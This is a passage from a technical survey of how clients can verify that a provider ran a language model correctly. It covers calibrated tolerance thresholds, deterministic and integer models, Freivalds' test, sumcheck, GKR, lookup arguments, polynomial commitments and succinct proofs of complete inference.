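The second method measures how much results differ between GPUs that run the model correctly. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of Nvidia GPU. For each operator and each pair of GPUs, they compared the outputs number by number and recorded percentiles of the differences, such as the size that 50% or 90% of them stay below. To set a threshold for each percentile, they took its largest value over all inputs and pairs of GPUs and multiplied it by three as a safety margin. An output passes if its differences from a reference run stay below the threshold at every percentile.

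For the language models tested, measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. In Qwen3-8B, most operators had measured errors between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, while the theoretical bounds were mostly between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the measured errors were much closer to the bounds.

The measured thresholds raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs of each model, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. Unlike the theoretical bounds, they are not proven to accept every honest output, and a new GPU or software update could push honest results outside them. The operator would have to measure them again whenever providers changed their hardware or software.

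#### Can a prover cheat within the region?

Yao and colleagues tested whether a dishonest prover could combine small permitted shifts to make the model predict a particular wrong token or label. They assumed that the prover knows the model, the input and the thresholds, and may alter any intermediate value as long as every operator stays within its region. They drew the target tokens and labels from five groups, sorted by the size of their gap to the model's own choice. They made 2,500 attempts per model against the theoretical bounds and 1,250 against the calibrated thresholds. The table gives the success rate in the group where the prover did best.

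| Region | Qwen3-8B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bounds | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case bounds | 12.6% | 58.6% | 0% |

In one group of attempts to change its output, BERT-large, an older language model used here to classify texts, gave the wrong label more than half the time. Every altered value was within the rounding error that the worst-case bound permits. On Qwen3-8B, even unsuccessful attempts within the worst-case bounds closed an average of at least 89% of the gap between the target and the model's own choice, compared with about 4% within the calibrated thresholds.

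Numerical analysts call a bound like the worst-case one "sound" because it always contains the honest result. For a verifier, this property is completeness, meaning that an honest prover passes. Catching a dishonest prover also requires the region to be narrow enough. The worst-case bounds are still useful for catching crude fraud, since Yao and colleagues expect a swapped model or undeclared quantization to produce results far outside them.

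The 0% for calibrated thresholds is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about near ties. The targets on Qwen3-8B were random tokens, which scored about 18 points below the winner in the closest of the five groups and about 26 points below in the farthest. The permitted shifts moved the scores by about 0.8 points on average, far too little to close such a gap. But a runner-up with half the winner's probability is only 0.7 points behind, and such runners-up are common in ordinary text. If the permitted shifts have a similar effect there, a dishonest prover could sometimes choose between the two best tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a rule for near ties in advance, such as choosing the token listed first in the vocabulary. This takes the choice away from the prover, but somebody still has to define "near", and a gap right at the limit can fall on either side.

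The tests also used FP32 throughout, whereas servers usually run language models in BF16, a 16-bit format whose $u = 2^{-8}$ is 65,536 times as large as FP32's. If a kernel added 4,096 terms in BF16, $ku$ would be about 16, and the worst-case formula only works when $ku$ is below 1. Kernels normally avoid this by keeping running totals in FP32, but they still round the result to BF16 at the end. Tolerance regions for BF16 therefore have to be wider, and the 0% may not carry over.

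### Deterministic kernels

The verifier would need no region if honest results always matched to the last digit. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this on a fixed machine by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, an ordinary kernel summing over 1,000 stored tokens might split the sum into four parts of 250 for separate processors when the server is quiet, but leave it whole when the server is busy. The batch-invariant kernel always uses parts of 256, with 232 in the last one. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

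This makes the server slower, because one fixed order can't be the fastest for every batch size. The lab timed 1,000 short replies from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The ordinary version of vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42, still 62% longer than the ordinary version. LMSYS, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), reported an average slowdown of about 34% for its own implementation.

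DeepSeek goes further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and describes the overhead of its batch-invariant kernels as "minimal". Its engineers wrote two attention kernels for decoding. One uses a single processor for each conversation, which is efficient when there are enough conversations to keep the GPU busy. The other handles the remaining conversations by spreading each over several processors, but adds the numbers in the same order. The engineers also replaced Nvidia's standard library for matrix products, and report that their version is at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases.

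Independent measurements of publicly available software are less favourable. Zhao and colleagues found in August 2026 that vLLM's batch-invariant mode cut the number of tokens per second by up to 74%. For a batch of 32 requests, one decoding step went from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. The two results are compatible, since DeepSeek tuned its kernels for its own models and vLLM has to support many. They suggest that the slowdown from determinism depends mostly on how much engineering a provider puts into it.

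Zhao and colleagues reduced the decoding step to 32.6 milliseconds without any new matrix kernels. They noticed that most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system, CoRun, therefore pads every decoding batch to a fixed size, 256 in their setup, with dummy tokens that it then ignores. It processes each prompt on its own. The padding works well on a busy server but badly on a quiet one, where dummy tokens fill nearly all the slots.

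CoRun guarantees the same reply regardless of what other users are doing, but it does not guarantee that prefill and decoding give the same numbers. A verifier who wanted an exact match would therefore have to generate the reply one token at a time, as the provider did, which is much slower than processing it all at once.

Existing deterministic modes don't always provide this match either. Qin and colleagues tested four configurations that the developers of vLLM and SGLang offer for reproducible output. On Llama 3.1-8B, three of them passed every comparison, while the fourth gave matching scores for prefill and decoding in only 3 of 384 cases. On Gemma 3-4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. In Gemma models, some layers attend only to nearby tokens, and the kernels handle that limit differently depending on what else is in the batch.

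The team's own server, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It comes with a computer-checked proof that batching, chunking and cached text cannot change the scores, as long as the compiler and the GPU work correctly. It decodes 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but is slower than vLLM's ordinary mode. So far it can't run most of the largest models, because it runs only on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

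Vosti's guarantee also covers only one fixed configuration. Qin and colleagues don't claim that two types of GPU, or two versions of a compiler, will give the same results. A verifier therefore needs the same kind of GPU and the same software as the provider, and a client with a laptop has neither. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the scores are right, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, a server that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic.

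### An integer model

Whole numbers avoid the problem because their sum is the same in any order, as long as the computer has room for all the digits. For example, 1000 + 4 + 4 is 1008 whichever numbers are added first. An integer model uses whole numbers in every step, so it has exactly one correct output for a given input and seed, on any hardware. Cryptographic proofs also need an integer model, because they cannot easily allow for rounding differences.

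In the integer model that Solberg derives from Qwen's weights, matrix products multiply 8-bit numbers. Even a sum of 32,768 products of two 8-bit numbers stays below about $2^{29}$, which fits in 32 bits. Values passed between steps have 24 bits. Where a step would produce a fraction, the model's definition specifies how to round it, so two honest parties always round the same way.

Converting the model to integers makes it less accurate, because an 8-bit number can take only 256 values and the conversion loses detail. On the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-2, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the BF16 original have the same top choice for the next token at 86.3% of positions, and the integer version's perplexity is 8.3% higher. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about real text. A value of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely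 tokens. Solberg traces about a third of the loss in accuracy to storing attention's queries and keys in 8 bits.

Better conversion can recover some of the loss. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so multiplying the queries and dividing the keys by the same factor leaves the score unchanged but affects how much detail each loses in rounding. By choosing this factor separately for each group of attention heads, Solberg removed 53% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B. The proof requires no extra work. Both integer models then scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

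FlashProve also relies on an integer model. According to Solberg, that model's preferred token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of WikiText-2 passages, against 13.7% for Solberg's Qwen2.5-32B. These figures don't compare the two conversions fairly, because FlashProve runs a different and much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, and starts from a version with 4-bit weights, which may account for part of its difference. FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks, so the effect of the changed tokens on users is harder to judge.

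The integer model disagrees with the original at 13.7% of positions but scores only 1.6 points lower on a test. Many of the changed tokens are probably near ties, where either choice makes sense. Even so, a provider can't answer customers with the original model and later prove the reply with the integer one. If the two models disagreed independently at that rate, they would agree on 20 tokens in a row only about 5% of the time. Disagreements may be rarer in a model's own writing, which is more predictable than Wikipedia, but a single one makes an exact proof fail. The provider therefore has to serve the integer model, and customers get its slightly lower accuracy even if no one asks for a proof.

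## Random algebraic checks of matrix products and layers

In an integer model, every operator has exactly one correct output, so a verifier can check a matrix product by recomputing it, which takes as much work as the original computation. A randomized test needs far fewer multiplications and still catches a single wrong entry with near certainty. Most cryptographic proofs of inference are built from such tests.

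### Freivalds' test

Suppose the prover claims that $XW = Y$, where $X$ has one row for each token and $W$ is a matrix of weights. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed drawing a random vector $r$ and comparing

$$X(Wr) \quad\text{with}\quad Yr$$

If $Y$ is correct, the two always agree. The verifier computes the vector $Wr$ first, so it only multiplies matrices by vectors.

For example, take

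$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix},\quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix},\quad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of $Y$ should be 50. The verifier draws $r = (2, 3)$ and computes $Wr = (28, 38)$, then $X(Wr) = (104, 236)$. It also computes $Yr = (104, 239)$. The second entries differ by 3, so the verifier rejects $Y$. The false entry is too large by 1, and the test multiplies this error by the second entry of $r$, so the verifier would miss it only if that entry were zero.

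Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$. Results that reach $p$ wrap around to 0, like the hours on a clock. If $p$ is 101, then 60 + 50 is 9. The same whole numbers also represent negative numbers and fractions. For example, −1 is 100, and one half is 51 because 2·51 = 102, which wraps around to 1.

Suppose the arithmetic is in a field of $p$ elements, and one row of $Y$ is off by $e_1$ in the first entry and by a nonzero $e_2$ in the second. The row passes only if $e_1 r_1 + e_2 r_2 = 0$. Whatever $r_1$ is, exactly one of the $p$ possible values of $r_2$ satisfies this, so the probability of missing the error is $1/p$. The same argument works for rows of any length, and further wrong rows can only make detection more likely. With a prime near two billion, one test misses a false product about once in two billion tries.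 *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) gives Freivalds' original bound as 1/2, which matches the formula when the entries of $r$ are only zeros and ones. Ten repetitions reduce that to about one in a thousand.

At the matrix sizes language models use, checking a product takes far less computation than computing it. To send 1,024 tokens through a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the prover does 1,024 · 4,096 · 4,096 multiplications, or about 17.2 billion. The verifier does about 16.8 million for $Wr$ and 4.2 million each for $X(Wr)$ and $Yr$. The total is about 25 million, nearly 700 times fewer than the prover does.

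The saving in time is smaller. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports measurements of the test on three kinds of chip, with ten repetitions in FP32. As expected, the check's time as a fraction of the matrix product's time was inversely proportional to the size of the matrices. The fraction was higher in BF16 because modern chips have special circuits that speed up large matrix products much more than the thin ones in the test. In floating point the test also needs a tolerance, so an error smaller than the tolerance will pass.

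The verifier must draw $r$ only after the prover has sent or committed to $Y$. If the prover knew in advance that $r$ would be (2, 3), it could add 3 to the first entry of a row and subtract 2 from the second without changing the result of the test, because 3·2 − 2·3 = 0. In the example, it could replace the correct second row (43, 50) with (46, 48), and the test would still give 236.

### Checking one token at a time

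Freivalds' test saves no computation when there is only one token. In the same layer, the prover needs 16.8 million multiplications to multiply one vector by $W$, and the verifier needs as many to compute $Wr$. This is a problem during decoding if a client wants to check each token as it arrives.

Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, get around this by computing $\tilde r = Wr$ in advance, which is possible because the weights don't change between requests. For each new input $x$ and claimed output $y$, the verifier checks whether

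$$y \cdot r = x \cdot \tilde r$$

This takes only 8,192 multiplications. The verifier can then discard $W$ and keep only $r$ and $\tilde r$. This cut the memory needed for VGG16, an image classifier, from 550 to 36 megabytes.

But the verifier now reuses the same $r$, so it must keep $r$ secret for as long as it is in use. Each check also lets the prover test a guess about $r$. Tramèr and Boneh show that over $n$ checks the soundness error grows by at most a factor of $n$. They use the prime $2^{24}-3$, which gives an error of about one in 17 million for a single check. After a million checks with the same $r$, the bound would be about 6%, so a verifier that runs many checks needs a larger field, repeated tests or a fresh $r$ from time to time.

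In *Slalom*, the verifier is a secure enclave, a part of the server's processor that keeps its data hidden from the rest of the machine. The enclave sends the matrix products to a fast but untrusted GPU, checks the results, and does the non-linear steps itself. This gave 6 to 20 times the throughput of running everything in the enclave. A secret $r$ works for a single verifier like this one, but not for convincing anyone else, because whoever learns $r$ can forge answers that pass the check.

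*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a secret. (The system is unrelated to the model Llama 4 Maverick, except that it uses the model as a test case.) If $r$ has only a few nonzero entries, computing $Wr$ needs only a few columns of $W$, but the check will almost certainly miss a single wrong entry in $y$. *Maverick* therefore applies an error-correcting code, which turns a list of numbers into a longer list so that changing even one number changes a large share of the result. Anyone can apply the code to the public weights once, in advance. For each token, the verifier applies it to $y$, picks a few random positions and tests a random combination of them. If a wrong $y$ changed at least 10% of the positions, the chance that 200 random picks would all miss the changes is less than one in a billion.

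The server does almost no extra work, since it would have computed the products anyway. A laptop that could not hold Llama 4's 400 billion weights checked 7 to 15 tokens per second this way. Converting the weights and inputs to integers raised perplexity by only 0.2%, much less than in Solberg's integer model, because the client converts back to floating point after every product.

In return, the client has to do the attention and other non-linear steps itself and receive the result of every matrix product. These results come to about 4.7 million numbers per token in a model shaped like Qwen2.5-32B. Merbaum and colleagues compressed the results, and their clients had a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A verifier needs another method to check a layer without downloading its output.

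### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a verifier confirm the sum of a huge number of terms without adding them up. It starts by turning a table of numbers into a polynomial.

Take a table with four numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 7, and label them with two bits as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The polynomial

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3 + x_1 - 2x_2 + 5x_1x_2$$

gives the right number for each label. For example, $f(1,0) = 3 + 1 = 4$. It is the only polynomial that matches the table and contains no squares or higher powers of a variable. Mathematicians call it the table's multilinear extension, because it also has values at points that aren't labels, such as $f(10, 2)$.

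We extend the table because a small change to it changes the polynomial almost everywhere. If the last number were 8 instead of 7, the polynomial would gain a term $x_1x_2$. In the field with 101 elements, the old and new polynomials agree only where $x_1$ or $x_2$ is zero, which is at 201 of the 10,201 points. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree $D$ agree at no more than a fraction $D/p$ of all points. One random point is therefore enough to tell a true table from a false one with high probability. The error-correcting code in *Maverick* works for a similar reason.

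Now suppose the prover claims to know the sum of the table, which is 15. The protocol has one round for each variable:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, $s_1(X) = f(X,0) + f(X,1)$. The verifier checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1)$ equals the claimed sum, then picks a random $r_1$ and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover sends $s_2(X) = f(r_1, X)$. The verifier checks that $s_2(0) + s_2(1)$ equals $s_1(r_1)$, then picks a random $r_2$.
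3. The verifier computes $f(r_1, r_2)$ and checks that it equals $s_2(r_2)$.

The table shows a run with $p = 101$, $r_1 = 10$ and $r_2 = 2$, for an honest prover and one who claims the sum is 16.

| Step | Honest prover (claims 15) | Dishonest prover (claims 16) |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1(X)$ | $4 + 7X$ | $4 + 8X$ |
| $s_1(0) + s_1(1)$ | 4 + 11 = 15, passes | 4 + 12 = 16, passes |
| $s_1(10)$ | 74 | 84 |
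| $s_2(X)$ | $13 + 48X$ | $13 + 58X$ |
| $s_2(0) + s_2(1)$ | 13 + 61 = 74, passes | 13 + 71 = 84, passes |
| $s_2(2)$ | 109, which is 8 | 129, which is 28 |
| $f(10, 2)$ | 109, which is 8, accepted | 8, rejected |

The dishonest prover can't send the true $s_1$, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 15. It has to send a different polynomial, and two different straight lines meet in at most one point. Here they meet at $X = 0$, so unless the verifier happens to draw $r_1 = 0$, the prover now has to defend a false value of $s_1(r_1)$. The second round works the same way. The prover has one chance in 101 to escape in each round, or about 2% overall. For $n$ variables and a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in each, the soundness error is at most

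$$\frac{nd}{|\mathbb{F}|}$$

where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of elements in the field.

Adding up a table of four numbers directly is easier than running the protocol. But a table of a billion numbers has only 30 variables, so the verifier does 30 quick rounds and then evaluates $f$ once at a random point. The main difficulty in using the protocol is getting that last value.

The prover's work is also moderate. The table shrinks by half in every round, so the total work over all rounds is only a small multiple of the table's size. Once $r_1 = 10$ is drawn, the prover combines the entries in pairs, as $(1-10)\cdot 3 + 10\cdot 4 = 13$ and $(1-10)\cdot 1 + 10\cdot 7 = 61$, which are the values of $s_2$ at 0 and 1. Combining these with $r_2 = 2$ gives $-13 + 122 = 109$, or 8 modulo 101, which is $f(10, 2)$.

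#### Removing the conversation

The protocol so far needs an online verifier to draw the random numbers. Most systems for language models avoid this with the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the prover gets each random number by hashing everything it has already sent. The prover can't choose a message to suit the random number, because changing the message changes the hash. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

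However, the prover can now try as many messages as it likes in private and publish only the one that works. According to Solberg, computing $Q$ hashes can multiply the original soundness error by up to $Q$. An error of one in 50 million is fine in a live exchange with a client, but a computer can make 50 million attempts quickly. Solberg's system therefore keeps its data in a field of about $2^{31}$ elements but draws the random numbers for sumcheck from an extension field of about $2^{124}$ elements, each made up of four elements of the smaller field.

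### From matrix products to whole networks

Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, showed how to check a matrix product with a single run of sumcheck. The entry of $Y$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is a sum over $k$ of the products $X_{ik}W_{kj}$. If $\tilde X$, $\tilde W$ and $\tilde Y$ are the multilinear extensions of the three matrices, with rows and columns labelled in bits, the same formula holds at every point of the field:

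$$\tilde Y(i, j) = \sum_{k \in \{0,1\}^{\log_2 n}} \tilde X(i, k)\,\tilde W(k, j)$$

where $n$ is the number of columns of $X$. The verifier picks a random point $(i, j)$, gets the value of $\tilde Y$ there, and uses sumcheck to confirm that it equals the sum on the right.

In the layer with 4,096 inputs, $k$ has 12 bits, so there are 12 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial, which has degree 2 because two factors depend on $k$. Three numbers are enough to describe it, so the prover sends 36 numbers in total. At the end, the verifier is left with two claims, one about the value of $\tilde X$ at a random point and one about the value of $\tilde W$ at another.

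The proof adds little to the prover's work. For two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, Thaler measured 18.2 seconds for ordinary multiplication with a simple program and 0.13 seconds for the prover's extra work, less than 1% of the multiplication time. Multiplying in the field took 73.7 seconds, so the choice of arithmetic affected the running time far more than the proof did. The verifier took 2.9 seconds, mostly to process the matrices.

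Freivalds' test is simpler and adds nothing to the prover's work, but sumcheck has an advantage when one product feeds into another. Suppose a prover raises a matrix to the 1,024th power by squaring it ten times. With Freivalds' test, the prover has to send all nine intermediate matrices, because the verifier multiplies each by a random vector. Thaler's protocol reduces the claim about the last matrix to a claim about the one before it, and so on back to the original, so the verifier never sees the intermediate matrices. This also checks that each step's input is the previous step's output, because the same claim covers both.

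#### Layered circuits

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum had already worked backward in this way in 2008, for a much wider class of computations. Their protocol, known as GKR, applies to any computation written as a circuit of additions and multiplications, arranged in layers so that each gate takes its two inputs from the layer before. *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) uses "doubly efficient" to mean that the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in time nearly proportional to the size of the input.

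Thaler numbers the layers from the output, so layer 1 is the output and layer $i+1$ feeds layer $i$. If $\tilde V_i$ is the multilinear extension of the values in layer $i$, then

$$\tilde V_i(z) = \sum_{b,c}\Big[\widetilde{\text{add}}_i(z,b,c)\big(\tilde V_{i+1}(b) + \tilde V_{i+1}(c)\big) + \widetilde{\text{mult}}_i(z,b,c)\,\tilde V_{i+1}(b)\,\tilde V_{i+1}(c)\Big]$$

Here $b$ and $c$ run over the labels of the gates in layer $i+1$. The functions $\text{add}_i$ and $\text{mult}_i$ describe the wiring. For example, $\text{add}_i(z,b,c)$ is 1 if gate $z$ adds the values of gates $b$ and $c$, and 0 otherwise.

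A claim about the output at a random point is a claim about this sum. Sumcheck reduces it to two claims about the next layer, at random points $b$ and $c$, and a further random step merges them into one. The verifier repeats this for each layer until it reaches a claim about the input, which it can check directly. For a circuit with $S$ gates in $D$ layers, the verifier's work grows roughly with the input size plus $D \log S$, if the wiring is regular enough to evaluate quickly. Thaler reduced the prover's work for such circuits to a constant multiple of the computation, and in the experiments the prover was less than ten times slower than a program that only ran the circuit.

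*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) was an early application of these protocols to neural networks, which are also sequences of layers. It combined Thaler's protocol for matrix products with a version of sumcheck for the activations. Circuits of this kind can only add and multiply, so the networks squared each value instead of using the usual non-linear functions. This reduced accuracy little on small tasks, and one network recognised 99.4% of handwritten digits correctly. In tests with a four-layer speech network, the protocol added about 5% to the server's work, and the client checked a batch of inputs 8 to 82 times faster than it could have run the network, depending on batch size. The client and server exchanged less than 8 kilobytes for a batch of 2,048 inputs.

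Unlike these networks, modern language models rely on functions such as softmax, which squaring cannot replace, and they have far more weights than a client can go through.

### Lookup tables for non-linear steps

Tramèr and Boneh found that non-linear steps took only about 1.5% of the computing time for VGG16 on a processor. These steps are much harder to handle in a proof, because neither exponentials nor rounding can be written as a short combination of additions and multiplications in a field. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) name them in *OpenLLM* as a major source of overhead in proofs for language models.

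Most current systems use lookup tables. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes sumcheck and lookups as its core building blocks. In an integer model, a function such as the exponential has a limited number of possible inputs, so the designer can list every input with its output in a table. The prover then has to show that each input-output pair in the trace appears in the table, but doesn't have to compute the function in the circuit.

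The usual way to show this is LogUp, which Haböck (2023), in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*, introduced. Let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be the values in the trace and $t_1, \dots, t_M$ the distinct entries of the table. All the $a_i$ are in the table exactly if there are numbers $m_j$ such that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{X - a_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{m_j}{X - t_j}$$

holds as an identity in $X$. For an honest prover, $m_j$ is the number of times that $t_j$ occurs in the trace.

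If the table contains 3, 4 and 5, and the trace contains 3, 5 and 3, the multiplicities are 2, 0 and 1. At $X = 10$, the left side is 1/7 + 1/5 + 1/7, which equals the right side, 2/7 + 0/6 + 1/5. If the trace contained a 6 instead of the 5, the left side would have a term $1/(X-6)$ that no table entry can produce. The two sides would then almost certainly differ at the single random $X$ where the verifier tests the identity.

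As with Freivalds' test, the prover must commit to the trace and the multiplicities before anyone draws $X$. If it knew that $X$ would be 10, it could make up for the false 6 by giving the table entry 4 a multiplicity of 3/2 (which is 52 in the field with 101 elements) and the entry 5 a multiplicity of 0. To look up a pair $(u, v)$ instead of a single number, the prover uses $u + \beta v$ with another random number $\beta$.

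Adding up billions of fractions sounds like a new problem, but Papini and Haböck (2023), in *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR*, point out that a layered circuit can do it. Two fractions have the sum

$$\frac{n_0}{q_0} + \frac{n_1}{q_1} = \frac{n_0q_1 + n_1q_0}{q_0q_1}$$

so if the circuit keeps numerators and denominators apart, it only has to add and multiply. It adds the fractions in pairs, then the results in pairs, and the GKR protocol checks this tree layer by layer. The only thing the prover has to commit to in addition to the trace and the table is the list of multiplicities.

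#### Rounding and softmax

A table of the numbers from 0 to 15 is enough to prove a rounding step. Suppose the model divides 45 by 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives 3. The prover states the result $c$ and proves that $45 + 8 - 16c$ is in the table. This value is 5 for $c = 3$, which is in the table, but 21 for $c = 2$, which is not. Solberg's system uses this method for nearly every rounding in the model.

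For softmax, Solberg subtracts each score from the largest one and looks up the corresponding exponential in a table with about eight million inputs. The table also rules out the prover's claimed maximum if it is too small, because some difference would then be negative and the table contains no negative inputs. A second check confirms that the claimed maximum is one of the scores.

These lookups are why a small part of the work of inference becomes a large part of the work of proving it. Solberg counts about $7 \times 10^{11}$ lookups for 16,384 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B. Papini and Haböck estimate that each lookup takes the prover 43 field multiplications, so the total would be about 30 trillion. Multiplying tokens by weights in the model itself takes around 500 trillion multiplications, but these are of 8-bit numbers. GPUs have dedicated circuits for 8-bit multiplication but not for field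 multiplication.

### Values must not wrap around

The proofs so far apply to arithmetic in a field, but the model is defined in ordinary whole numbers. An equation can be true in the field and false for whole numbers. With $p = 101$, for example, a prover can correctly show that 12 · 9 = 7, because 108 wraps around to 7.

The rounding check above has the same weakness. With $p = 101$, a prover could claim that 45 divided by 16 rounds to 22. Then $45 + 8 - 16\cdot 22 = -299$, which is 4 in this field, and 4 is in the table. To rule this out, the proof needs a second lookup showing that the claimed result $c$ is between 0 and 5. In that range, $16c$ is at most 80, which is too small for a wrong answer to wrap around to a value in the table, so only 3 passes.

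Solberg gives a realistic example with the prime $p = 2{,}130{,}706{,}433$. One step of the model adds up the squares of a vector's entries, then rescales the sum by a power of two until it falls between $2^{14}$ and $2^{16}$. For a sum of 130,050, an honest prover divides by 4 and gets about 32,512. But 130,050 multiplied by $2^{14}$ is $p + 32{,}767$, which reduces to 32,767 modulo $p$ and also falls in the permitted range. Without a further check, a dishonest prover could pass off the sum as about 2. The system prevents this with a lookup that allows scaling up only for sums below $2^{16}$.

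A larger prime makes such overlaps easier to avoid but slows down the arithmetic. In *SafetyNets*, repeated squaring made the values grow quickly from layer to layer. When Ghodsi and colleagues scaled weights and inputs by 16 before rounding them, the largest value in one network was about $10^{15}$, which fits in a field of $2^{61}-1$ elements. Scaling by 64 raised it to over $10^{21}$, too large for that field. Merbaum and colleagues can use a 31-bit prime because their client converts the numbers again before each product, so the values don't keep growing from one product to the next. Solberg also uses a 31-bit prime, but proves everything inside the field and so needs an explicit bound for every step.

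Lookups have their own no-wrap condition, which is that a single proof must contain fewer than $p$ of them. If a false value $a$ appears exactly $p$ times in the trace, its terms add up to $p/(X-a)$, which is zero because $p$ is zero in the field, so the false values vanish from the identity. Solberg's longest proof has more than $300p$ lookups, so the system splits them into groups of about a billion, each with its own multiplicities. *Logup* (Soukhanov, 2025) describes a variant for small tables that avoids this overflow.

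### Committing to the weights as a polynomial

Each matrix product leaves the verifier to check a claimed value of $\tilde W$ at a random point. That value depends on every entry of $W$, so computing it takes at least as many multiplications as there are weights. For a single token, this is about as much work as running the layer. In *SafetyNets*, the client computed this value itself and saved work only because it went through the weights once for hundreds or thousands of inputs.

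This is impractical for most clients of a large language model. A verifier who read all 400 billion weights of Llama 4 Maverick would read more than 20 times as many as the model uses for one token. If the provider keeps its weights secret, the verifier can't read them.

A polynomial commitment solves this. The prover commits to $\tilde W$ once, with a short string. When a verifier later asks for the value of $\tilde W$ at some point, the prover sends it with a short proof that it is the committed polynomial's value there. A plain Merkle tree of the weights isn't enough, because it only lets the prover reveal individual entries, and the value at a random point depends on all of them.

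One way to build such a commitment is to use the halving step from sumcheck, which turned the table 3, 1, 4, 7 into 13, 61 and then into 8. The prover commits to the full table, then to each shorter table as the random numbers arrive. The verifier opens a few random positions and checks that each opened entry of a shorter table follows from two entries of the table before it.

On its own, this spot check would miss a change to a single entry, so the prover first applies an error-correcting code to the table. The halving steps preserve the code. In Solberg's system, the code doubles the length of the table, and any two valid encodings differ in more than half their positions. A false table therefore differs from the true one in so many places that a modest number of random openings will reveal a discrepancy. The verifier opens 153 positions in each block of weights, however many weights there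 are.

The prover needs the same kind of commitment for the trace. Checks of lookups and non-linear steps also end in claims about the values of polynomials at random points. These polynomials describe the intermediate results, and the verifier cannot check the claims without the commitment.

Each of these openings reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that someone with about 19,000 proofs could work out every weight, which is harmless if the weights are already public but would expose those of a closed model. FlashProve uses a commitment that hides the weights, but only for a limited number of proofs. Solberg says one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests.

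## Succinct proofs of complete inference

A succinct proof is much shorter than the computation it covers, and checking it takes less time than rerunning the computation. If the prover can write it without questions from the verifier, it is a SNARK, short for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". For a language model, the prover combines sumcheck, lookups and polynomial commitments into one chain of checks that leads from the reply back to the committed weights.

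zkLLM (2024) was an early system of this kind. According to Solberg, it used sumcheck for matrix products, lookups for most other steps and a separate protocol for attention, and it proved each inference in under 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Gailly and colleagues object that zkLLM covers only some components of inference, such as softmax, and that its successor zkGPT covers a single token. Their DeepProve and Solberg's Sable both prove complete replies. Anthropic's FlashProve proves less about the reply but handles a much larger model.

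### One proof from start to finish

Suppose a client sends a 3,000-token prompt to a server running Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, and the model generates a 1,097-token reply.

The provider committed to the weights long before this request, and every proof for this model refers to that commitment.

To prove the reply, the prover runs the model over the prompt and the reply together, as in prefill. The run leaves out the last token of the reply because nothing follows it, so it covers 3,000 + 1,097 − 1 = 4,096 positions. DeepProve also checks the finished sequence in this way. If a prover treated every new token as a separate run over all the tokens before it, a 1,000-token reply would require about 500,000 positions. According to Gailly and colleagues, the alternative to separate runs is to model the server's memory inside the proof, which also takes a lot of computation.

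During this run, the prover commits to each layer's intermediate values in turn and counts how often it uses each entry of the lookup table. After the last layer, it commits to these counts, and only then obtains the random numbers for the lookup test.

The prover now works backward, starting with the tokens of the reply. At temperature zero, each token $y$ must have the highest score $z_y$, and if two tokens tie, the one listed first in the vocabulary wins. For every token $j$ in the vocabulary, the prover shows that

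$$z_y - z_j - [j < y]$$

appears in a table that contains no negative numbers. The bracket is 1 if $j$ comes before $y$ in the vocabulary and 0 otherwise. Say tokens 0, 1 and 2 have scores of 700, 912 and 912. Token 1 passes, because 912 − 700 − 1 = 211 and 912 − 912 − 0 = 0. If the prover claims token 2, the comparison with token 1 gives 912 − 912 − 1 = −1, and the proof fails. The vocabulary has 152,064 entries, so this reply requires about 167 million comparisons.

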